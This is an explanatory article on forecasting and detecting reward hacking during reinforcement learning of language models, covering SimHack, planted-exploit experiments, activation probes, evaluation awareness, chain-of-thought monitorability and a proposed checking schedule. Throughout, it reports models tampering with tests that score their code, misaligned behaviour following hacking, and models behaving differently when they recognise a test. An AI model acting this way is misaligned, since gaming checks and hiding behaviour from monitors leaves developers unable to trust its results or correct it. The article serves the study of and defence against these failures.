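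The most direct indicator of a late jump is the number of complete successes, even when it is too small to see on a plot of average reward. When the success rate u is small, the equation above implies that 1/u falls in a straight line. Suppose the success rate is 0.100% around step 100 and 0.125% around step 200. Then 1/u falls from 1,000 to 800, and the line reaches zero near step 600, which is where the jump is predicted. If each rate is measured over 100 steps of 768 rollouts, the two rates are based on only about 77 and 96 successes, so the jump could plausibly come anywhere from step 450 to well past step 1,000. The papers discussed here don't test this extrapolation, and it assumes one strategy and equally difficult prompts. In practice, it is useful for distinguishing a run with slowly increasing successes from one with none.

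Large mixed training sets can hide jumps. If 5% of the prompts go from never solved to always solved, the average pass rate rises by only 5 percentage points. Many such jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking the problems that the starting model fails on every attempt.

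## Predicting when reward hacking takes over a run

A late rise in reward can come from reward hacking instead of legitimate improvement, for example when the model interferes with the tests that score its code. Once hacking dominates, further training mostly makes the model better at hacking, and the behavior can carry over to other tasks. Developers would therefore like to know in advance how many steps they can train with a given recipe before hacking dominates.

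Forecasting when reward hacking takes over a run requires a clearly defined event. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the hacking onset, t50, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack the reward.

### Why the reward curve gives little warning

Suppose a model solves half of its problems honestly, and in 1% of its rollouts it uses an exploit that always passes. Even if every exploit replaces a wrong answer, the pass rate rises by only 0.01, from 0.50 to 0.51. That increase is well within the noise of a single step's average reward.

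As the exploit spreads, the pass rate rises, which is what the developer hopes to see. If the model can solve half of the problems, and half of its rollouts use the exploit whether or not it could have solved the problem, the pass rate is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.75. Held-out prompts don't reveal the problem either, because the same flawed check scores them.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known flaws, and used a complete set only for measurement. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. A sigmoid fitted to the incomplete-test curve could predict its final value correctly and still be very misleading about how well the model programs.

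### An earlier law for true reward

Any reward is a simplified stand-in for what developers want. Even verifiable rewards check only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The best-known law for the gap between training reward and true reward comes from work on learned scorers, where researchers call the problem reward over-optimization.

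Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller scorers to imitate its preferences, then trained a language model against the smaller ones. The gold reward first rose and then fell, following

R = d × (α − β ln d)

where R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model, and α and β are fitted constants. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, this is d = 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55.

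The formula also implies that the gain returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the constants. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly linearly. A run whose gold reward peaked at step 100 would therefore lose its entire gain by about step 270.

Gao and colleagues tested this kind of law by extrapolation on a related method, which samples n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, β changed smoothly with the size of the smaller scorer, while α could stay the same. The amount of training data for the scorer had a less regular effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work gives no explicit law for it. *Scaling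 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate scorer.

The gold reward is not available during a live run. Developers can have people or a more thorough check grade a sample of rollouts, but they need precise grades at several distances to see the curve bend. In the example above, lowering β by 10%, from 0.30 to 0.27, moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to 106. The law also describes a gradual decline under a learned scorer. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour a lot while adding little divergence, and a single exploit in a test program may be such a change.

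### A simple growth model

A simple equation illustrates what the onset depends on. It isn't a fitted law. Let h be the share of rollouts that hack. Training learns from differences between rollouts, so hacking can spread only while some rollouts hack and others don't. The simplest assumption is that growth is proportional to both shares:

dh/dt = k × h × (1 − h)

Here t is the training step and k is the growth rate. If the share at the start is h0, the onset is at

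t50 = (1/k) × ln((1 − h0)/h0)

| Starting rate h0 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 184 steps | 92 steps | 46 steps |
| 0.1% | 138 steps | 69 steps | 35 steps |
| 1% | 92 steps | 46 steps | 23 steps |
| 10% | 44 steps | 22 steps | 11 steps |

Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start delays onset by about 2.3/k steps, where k is the growth rate per step. Halving k doubles the time to onset. A recipe that starts with 0.1% hacking and k = 0.1 therefore reaches onset after 69 steps, while one that starts with 1% and k = 0.05 takes 92 steps, even though its starting rate is ten times higher.

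With h0 = 0.1% and k = 0.1, hacking reaches 1% at step 23, 10% at step 47, 50% at step 69 and 90% at step 91. Until step 47, about two-thirds of the way to onset, the exploit can add less than 10 percentage points to the pass rate. The developer then has about 20 steps left before onset.

The equation treats all prompts alike, leaves out chance variation and keeps k constant, although a real exploit spreads more slowly where honest answers already earn full reward. It may also overestimate how fast rare exploits spread, since rare behaviour grows much more slowly in the equation of Cheng and colleagues.

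### Starting rates in a planted exploit

The most direct test of starting rates comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), in which Jessica Li trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to write a story about an ancient forest. The reward included a bonus for a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run had 100 steps of 128 rollouts. The last column of the table gives the growth rate at which the simple model matches each result.

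| Bonus word | Share of answers at the start | Steps to reach 50% | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

The order is as expected, but the growth rate isn't constant. The growth rate for "midnight" would put the onset for "Tuesday" near step 28, but "Tuesday" had still not reached 50% at step 100. Part of the delay is waiting for the first examples, since at 0.16% the word appears about once every five steps. "Tuesday" also fits badly in a forest story, and the model ended up writing different kinds of stories to include it, which it didn't need to do for "copper".

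The lowest rates are uncertain too. All the published percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 640, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. If the sample was only 640 answers, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. The results support this for exploits with probabilities down to about 0.16%, but a much rarer exploit may never appear in a run of fixed length. An exploit with a one-in-a-million probability per rollout has only about a 1.3% chance of appearing in 12,800 rollouts, unless training on other answers makes it more likely.

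In other runs, the word was "silver" and the ordinary task was to follow writing rules. Half the answers contained the word after 38 to 77 steps, depending only on how the rules counted towards the reward. Hacking spread fastest (38 steps) when an answer had to satisfy every rule, which the model almost never managed. It also spread faster when the rules were trivially easy (47 and 51 steps) than when the model could gradually improve (58 and 77). If all rollouts earn the same ordinary score, they differ only in the bonus, so training can reinforce only what earns it. Li's post gives one figure per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

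### When the starting rate misleads

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied an exploit that models could learn before reinforcement learning. The models solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, but they can also change the puzzle or its test. Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to hack.

They then fine-tuned models that had not hacked on 15,599 worked answers from a stronger model. About 1.2% of these answers contained a hack, because the researchers had kept only answers that passed the test, and a successful hack also passes. After this fine-tuning, all the models still hacked at rates near zero. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B started to exploit the test within 100 steps, and their hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the same answers, stayed near zero throughout.

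A measured rate near zero didn't separate the models that would hack from the one that wouldn't. Small samples are part of the problem, because finding no hacks in 1,000 answers is compatible with any true rate up to about 0.3%. In the growth model with k = 0.1, a starting rate of 0.3% gives an onset at step 58, while 0.001% gives step 115.

A second experiment by Khalifa and colleagues gives better evidence that the initial tendency matters. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 worked answers, of which 5, 10 or 20% were hacks, and kept everything else the same. Hacking began later in the runs with 5% than in those with 10 or 20%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of hacks affected only the timing, and hacking eventually reached about 80% in every case. For Qwen2.5-3B, hacking in the 5% version levelled off at about 19%, so it never reached t50. A forecast of t50 therefore has to include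 the chance that a run never reaches it. EleutherAI, a research group, also reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another.

Models with similar hacking rates can also differ in how fast hacking will spread. Beigi and colleagues continued training a model that already hacked in 40% of its rollouts, this time with the complete tests, and hacking fell to 3%. When they restored the flawed tests, it returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas the original run had taken 164 steps to reach that rate. The 3% rate was therefore a poor guide to how quickly the model would return to an exploit it had already learned.

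Deng and colleagues found cases where the model with the higher starting rate took substantially longer to reach onset. Changing the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt or the learning rate also moved the onset for the same starting model. Forecasting the onset therefore requires information about the whole training recipe.

### How SimHack simulates a run

SimHack replaces the language model with a table of probabilities. For each training prompt, the table gives the chance that a rollout is correct, a hack or neither. The simulator first learns from completed runs how these probabilities change during training. It then predicts when reward hacking will take over under a new recipe, in five steps.

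1. Sample many answers to every prompt from the starting model, and use them to estimate the initial probabilities.
2. Select the next batch of prompts in the order set by the recipe, and draw the behaviour of each rollout at random from the current probabilities.
3. Give each simulated rollout its reward and compute its advantage within the group, as GRPO does.
4. Use the advantages to update the probabilities for all prompts, including those not in the batch.
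5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run, and record the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

Deng and colleagues simulate each recipe 100 times. Because the rollouts are random, the result is a distribution of onset times.

The simulator stores probabilities as log ratios, ln(p_correct/p_other) and ln(p_hack/p_other), and training adds an offset Δ to each. Suppose a prompt starts with 30% correct answers, 1% hacks and 69% other answers. If the hacking offset rises to 3 and the correct-answer offset stays at zero, the share of hacks rises to 17%. At a hacking offset of 5, it reaches 60%, and correct answers fall to 12% even though their own offset hasn't changed.

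At each step, the change in an offset depends on

g = a × Δ + b

The number b is a push that doesn't depend on the prompt's earlier changes, while a strengthens or weakens those changes. SimHack smooths g by averaging it over recent steps, scales it by the recipe's learning rate and adds the result to Δ.

Both a and b depend on the rollouts in the batch. For each prompt and behaviour, SimHack learns short lists of numbers describing how strongly it influences others and is influenced by them. A hack with a high advantage on one prompt can therefore raise the probability of hacking on another. Fitting adjusts these lists and the amount of smoothing so that the predicted probabilities match the behaviour recorded at each step of the completed runs as closely as possible.

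### Testing SimHack on unseen recipes

Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs with 33 settings, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. All the runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In 305 of them, the model could influence the test that scored its code. In the other 20, it could earn full reward with code that worked only for the examples in the prompt.

For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of one recipe on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. The table shows the average error in the median onset. The last column shows the error when five of the real runs are used to predict the other five.

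| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13% | 17% |
| Random order, second version | 14% | 28% |
| Prompts with most hacking first | 8% | 27% |
| Prompts with most hacking last | 18% | 45% |
| Easiest prompts first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19% | 40% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8% | 22% |
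| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean that hacking never reached 50%. When hacking stays below that level, Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for both real and simulated runs. Correctly predicting that a recipe won't reach onset is useful, but it is different from predicting the step at which onset occurs. Excluding this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

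The right-hand column shows how much the onset varies by chance. Using the median of all ten real runs as the prediction would still give about half the error of the five-run estimate, because that median lies between the medians of the two halves. SimHack's average error is about that size, so this test could hardly have shown a better result.

SimHack also ranked the recipes well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed median onsets, compared with 0.67 for five real runs. The 0.85 figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight recipes.

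SimHack was less impressive at predicting early onsets. A cautious developer may care most about the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. For this step, Deng and colleagues use an error measure that penalises a late prediction four times as heavily as an early one. SimHack's average error was 0.079, practically the same as the 0.083 for the five real runs, but it did clearly worse with 32 rollouts per prompt (0.144 against 0.038).

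### Choosing the order of the prompts

A developer who can't remove every flaw from a check may still be able to delay the onset of hacking by changing the order of the training prompts. Deng and colleagues designed and simulated several such orders, then trained real models with the four most promising. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four standard orders (random, easiest first, most hacking first and least hacking first). Before the onset, the share of answers that were correct without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

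The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay is due to the simulator. The researchers had designed the new orders to delay hacking, and they didn't train models with the designs that SimHack rejected. A careful design chosen without simulation might have done nearly as well.

Two other patterns are useful even without a simulator. Putting the easiest prompts first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did, possibly because honest successes become rare once only hard prompts remain. Using more rollouts per prompt can also make hacking start earlier, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Both are common ways to make training more efficient, so a developer who uses either should check for hacking more often.

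SimHack can also identify the prompts from which hacking is most likely to spread. These aren't necessarily the prompts with the most suspicious answers. In the runs where passing the examples was enough, many answers were ordinary failed attempts that happened to pass, but the answers that eventually took over were much rarer ones written specifically for the examples.

### What limits SimHack

SimHack learns separate numbers for every prompt, so it can only simulate recipes that use the same prompts as the reference runs. A developer with new problems needs new reference runs. The tests also cover only one model family, with at most 4 billion parameters, answers of up to 1,536 tokens and LoRA training. The step from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is encouraging, but the step to a large commercial model is much larger, and such a model might also find exploits that a smaller one can't carry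 out.

The simulator is also limited to hacks that a program can recognise. It learns from labelled rollouts, in which an exploit that nobody has noticed would count as a correct answer. SimHack is therefore most useful when developers know about a flaw but can't fix it completely.

Whether the simulator saves compute depends on how many recipes the developer wants to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49, so the simulator appears to save compute once it replaces three runs. But this comparison leaves out the initial sampling, which draws 1,024 answers for each of 992 prompts. That is about a million rollouts, as many as roughly 20 full training runs of average length with 256 rollouts per step. The developer needs this sample only once per starting model and could probably use a smaller one, though it would miss the rarest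 exploits.

SimHack also makes its entire forecast before the run starts. The published method has no step for correcting that forecast if hacking grows faster or slower than expected, even though the first part of the run contains relevant evidence.

### Updating the forecast from early steps

A developer who has a program that recognises the exploit can count hacks from the first step and estimate the growth rate directly. In the simple growth model, ln(h/(1 − h)) rises by k at every step. Suppose a hypothetical run with 256 rollouts per step has 13 hacks in steps 1 to 10 and 38 in steps 21 to 30. The rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, which gives k = 0.054 and an onset near step 103.

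With so few hacks, sampling error alone allows an onset anywhere from about step 75 to step 210, and hacks often cluster on a few prompts, which widens the range further. Even so, the forecast shows that the developer should inspect the run well before step 75. Nobody appears to have tested this method on real runs, so developers should try it first on completed runs with the same flaw.

Early rollouts may also show which exploit will spread first. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge and added a bonus for one superficial feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. They defined the onset as the step at which the bonus and the feature had both become clearly visible, which came between steps 68 and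 478.

For the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets, they used an odds ratio to measure how closely the feature was associated with good answers. This is the odds that a good answer contains the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer does. If 10% of good answers and 5% of poor ones contain it, the ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.05/0.95) = 2.1. A ratio of 1 means no association.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset |
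|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, runs with a higher ratio had an earlier onset. A plausible reason is that training on good answers also reinforces whatever other features they contain. But there are only three runs per task, and the table leaves out the two runs without hacking, so it can't show whether the ratio would have predicted that those runs wouldn't hack.

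The odds ratio concerns how soon the model discovers the exploit. How fast the exploit then spreads seems to depend on how easily the model can produce it. When Wang, Hao and colleagues explicitly asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the required format in only 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. In training, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers, while the others spread much faster. Asking the model for a known exploit before training takes little compute and helps show whether the exploit is likely to spread quickly.

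During the run, Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint a fixed set of exploits, answers that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the checkpoint whether each answer solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Other language models graded the replies. The probe score is the share of answers for which the checkpoint did well on all three questions.

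The score reached 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained 25%. Among checkpoints with less than 5% visible hacking, hacking 20 steps later averaged 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. This is the most direct published evidence that a measurement early in a run can predict later hacking.

The evidence comes from one kind of task with planted flaws. The threshold of 0.35 describes these runs and was not fixed in advance. The method also needs example answers that use the exploit, so it can't be used for an unknown flaw.

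A related method estimates the probability of exploits that are still too rare to count. In a blog post on indicators of reward hacking, EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. The estimated rate was about 100,000 times too low at the first checkpoint, but after three checkpoints the trend in the estimates perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it didn't. However, the models learned from worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, and most of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI considers the task unrealistically easy.

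### Detecting hacks in progress

Several methods often described as early warning only detect hacking that is already happening. A detector identifies whether a particular answer is a hack or whether hacking has started. A forecast estimates the chance that hacking will take over within a given number of steps, and it can be checked only against what happens later.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. The classifier estimates, token by token, whether a model is hacking while it is still writing its answer.

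They tested the classifier on model versions fine-tuned on data containing 5 to 90% hacking examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was between 0.76 and 0.95 across three model families. The signal appears early in an answer, not early in a training run. None of the models had learned to hack through reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these results whether activations change before hacking spreads.

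Beigi and colleagues followed activations through reinforcement-learning runs. Three signals appeared in the activations 4 to 7 steps before the corresponding answers to the researchers' questions, the last at about step 96, long before hacking became common. But the researchers identified the patterns from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken over, and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints. In a live run, a developer would need patterns from an earlier run and would have to show that they carry over to the new one.

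Some signals coincide with the onset for mathematical reasons. Prime Intellect reports that the variance of the hidden bonus within a group peaked within two steps of when hacking took off. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability h is h × (1 − h), which is largest at h = 50%. The peak therefore marks t50 and can't provide advance warning.

Logs can also show when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to compare early and late rollouts and search for the step at which an exploit appeared. Its best version came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of six runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed hacking in three of the six runs. Finding the onset afterwards helps developers choose a checkpoint to return to and gives them the dated examples they need to fit and test a forecasting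 method.

A detector's errors also affect any forecast that uses its counts. Suppose the true hacking rate is 0.1% and a detector catches 90% of hacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. It will report a rate of about 1.1%, and more than 90% of the flagged answers will be honest. With k = 0.1, the growth model then predicts an onset at step 45 instead of step 69. A developer should therefore check a sample of flagged answers by hand before using the starting rate in a forecast.

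## Other changes in behaviour and when to check for them

A run can follow its forecast reward curve exactly and still produce a model that refuses fewer harmful requests, behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, or writes reasoning that reveals less about what it is doing. These changes are hard to forecast partly because many studies measure them only before and after training. Those two measurements show how much a behaviour changed, but not whether it changed gradually, which would have let a developer extrapolate from an early trend, or suddenly late in the run.

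### Misaligned behaviour after hacking

A model is misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving a user. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that misaligned behaviour rose when models learned to hack production training environments, which developers use to train their products. If misalignment stays low until hacking spreads, a low misalignment score early in the run is a poor predictor of the final score. The hacking rate is then a better warning sign than early misalignment scores, and a forecast of when hacking will start also indicates when misalignment is likely to rise.

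In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that hacking may lead to misalignment because a model that exploits a check learns to treat the check as separate from the task. It can then apply the same approach elsewhere, for instance by concealing its intentions. But EleutherAI's experience with Qwen 3 models suggests that hacking doesn't always spread to other behaviour. A rise in hacking is therefore a good reason to test for misalignment immediately, but it doesn't predict how much misalignment the tests will find.

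### Recognising tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

The two figures are compatible with very different forecasts. If awareness grew by the same number of percentage points per step, doubling the length of the run would bring it to 39%. If its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), grew linearly instead, as in the simple model of hacking, it would reach 77%. Measuring awareness halfway through the original run would help to decide between these patterns, because the first implies 11% at that point and the second 7%. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, small enough to tell 11% from 7%.

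Evaluation awareness also makes other measurements less reliable. Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) write that it has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of cases where it doesn't recognise a test and never where it does. If awareness rises from 2% to 20.6% of cases, the measured misbehaviour rate falls by almost a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.2%, although the model behaves no better in real use. A developer who plots misbehaviour over a run should therefore also plot awareness on the same test.

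### How much the written reasoning reveals

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. One way to measure this is to show a monitor (usually another language model) answers that contain a known violation and calculate the share it flags.

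According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. The company proposes common capability limits for the industry, with monitorability as the main criterion for passing the first one. The finding suggests that monitoring may also become harder during a long run, but a trend across models doesn't show how quickly this would happen within one run.

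Training can also reduce monitorability directly if the reward depends on the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), because the model may then learn to write reasoning that looks good without changing what it does. OpenAI found that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to grading in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses showed no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitorability to degrade under enough training pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis and notes that Anthropic has made the same mistake.

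The strength of a finding of "no clear reduction" depends on the sample size. If a monitor flags 80% of 500 known violations at one checkpoint, the result at the next can differ by up to 5 percentage points by chance alone. A decline of 1 point per checkpoint would therefore take several checkpoints to detect.

### Losses outside the training domain

Cheng and colleagues give the most detailed record of how mathematics training affects other abilities. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems as their Qwen model and tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The table shows some of the scores before and after training, in percent.

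| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | Correct calls to software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | Recognising false answers | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
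| WildGuardTest | Refusing the right requests | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight benchmarks, although some of these changes were under 1 point. A developer who predicted the direction of Gemma's changes from the Qwen run alone would have been wrong on those eight.

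The losses in refusals and in recognising false answers matter because the training data covered neither. In one HaluEval item, the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, and the proposed answer was that *First for Women* had started earlier. The original Qwen model correctly reported an error, but the trained one accepted the answer.

Changing the training data doesn't affect every score in the same way either. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems, Qwen's WildGuardTest score fell less, to 70.6% instead of 66.3%, but its ToolUse and IFEval scores fell 2 to 3 points further.

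The timing of the losses is unknown. Cheng and colleagues tracked five benchmarks during the Qwen runs, and all five improved. The benchmarks that got worse have scores only from before training and from step 200, so it is unclear whether scores at step 50 would have given any warning.

### Problems the model stops solving

Coverage, meaning pass@k for a large k, can also fall while the pass rate rises. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem before and after training on mathematics. BoxNet is a set of planning puzzles about moving boxes.

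| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 51.4 → 67.2 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 33.2 → 51.2 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 17.9 → 28.7 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 36.2 → 39.4 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 12.8 → 19.2 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

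The most common pattern was a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. Coverage grew where the starting model rarely succeeded, as on BoxNet, where Gemma's coverage grew even though its pass@1 fell. Pass@16 rose in all six rows of the table, so sampling only 16 answers would have missed every drop in coverage.

Some of these losses may be due to chance. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems that the trained model never solved. In 1,024 attempts at each, the starting model had solved one three times and the other once. If training had not changed the true success rate on the first problem, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three successes came from the starting model. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant change on either year's AIME.

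Other losses are too large for that explanation. On one problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, the starting model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. One of the successful programs sorted the numbers first. After training on mathematics and code, every program the model wrote for the problem ran out of time, although pass@1 on the benchmark as a whole rose from 19.7% to 31.6% over the same run.

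A narrower range of strategies may explain part of this. On 240 questions, with up to 16 answers each, the mathematics-trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. However, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question, so training also made some rare strategies more common.

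### Why the training reward can't forecast these changes

The two-stage model from which Cheng and colleagues derived the scaling laws also describes how training on one problem changes behaviour on another. With a single training prompt, the rule is

new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × (its growth factor on the training prompt)^c

where c measures how much the two problems overlap in the model's internal features. The growth factor is the strategy's probability on the training prompt now, divided by its probability there at the start.

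Suppose there are only two strategies, A and B, and only A is valid on the training prompt. Training raises A from 50% to 90% and lowers B from 50% to 10%, so their growth factors are 1.8 and 0.2. On another task, the model initially picks A 30% of the time and B 70%. With c = 1, the new weights are 0.30 × 1.8 = 0.54 and 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14, which normalise to 79% and 21%. Success on that task rises from 30% to 79% if it needs A, but falls from 70% to 21% if it needs B. With c = 0, the probabilities on the other task stay at 30% and 70%.

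The training reward rises from 50% to 90% in all three cases. Neither it nor the held-out pass rate contains information about the overlap or about which strategy the other task needs, since the held-out prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. A developer can fit either curve perfectly and still not know in which direction performance on the other task will change. This is a simplified model, but it shows that more data points on these curves wouldn't solve the problem.

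Coverage is also hard to infer from the average reward, because pass@1,024 depends mostly on problems with success rates near 1 in 1,000, which have almost no effect on that average. If the success rate on one problem falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, its contribution to pass@1 drops by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts drops from 64% to 10%.

### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

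Some behaviours are unacceptable even at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate still compatible with zero cases at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and 1,000 samples give a 63% chance.

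Seeing a behaviour takes far fewer samples than measuring how its rate changes. Three cases in 3,000 samples are compatible with any rate from about 0.02% to 0.29%. A developer needs about 23,500 samples at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. At 768 rollouts per step, 31 training steps produce about as many answers as one checkpoint needs. Forecasting a trend in a rare behaviour therefore takes many samples, even if the trend is perfectly regular.

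The samples also have to be independent. If a developer draws 30 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.1, the 3,000 answers carry as much information as about 770 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.39%. Drawing one answer to each of 3,000 different prompts avoids this and requires no more sampling.

### A schedule of checks

Before the run, a developer should measure every behaviour of interest on the starting model, using the same prompts, sampling settings and monitor as later checks. Otherwise a difference in the test can be mistaken for a change in the model. The following schedule would suit a run of 1,000 steps with 768 rollouts each. Its numbers are starting points, because no published study has tested such a schedule.

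| Behaviour | When to check during the run | Sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | Every step | The training rollouts themselves | 1% of rollouts over 10 steps |
| Misaligned actions | Every 100 steps, and at once if exploits pass their threshold | 3,000 different scenarios | 9 confirmed cases |
| Evaluation awareness | With every check for misaligned actions | The same 3,000 answers | Twice the starting rate |
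| Monitorability | Every 250 steps | 500 answers with a known violation | A fall of 5 points |
| Refusals, instruction following, tool use | Every 250 steps | 1,000 prompts for each | A fall of 4 points |
| Coverage | At the end | 1,024 answers to each of 30 hard problems | A problem that falls from 10 or more correct answers to none |

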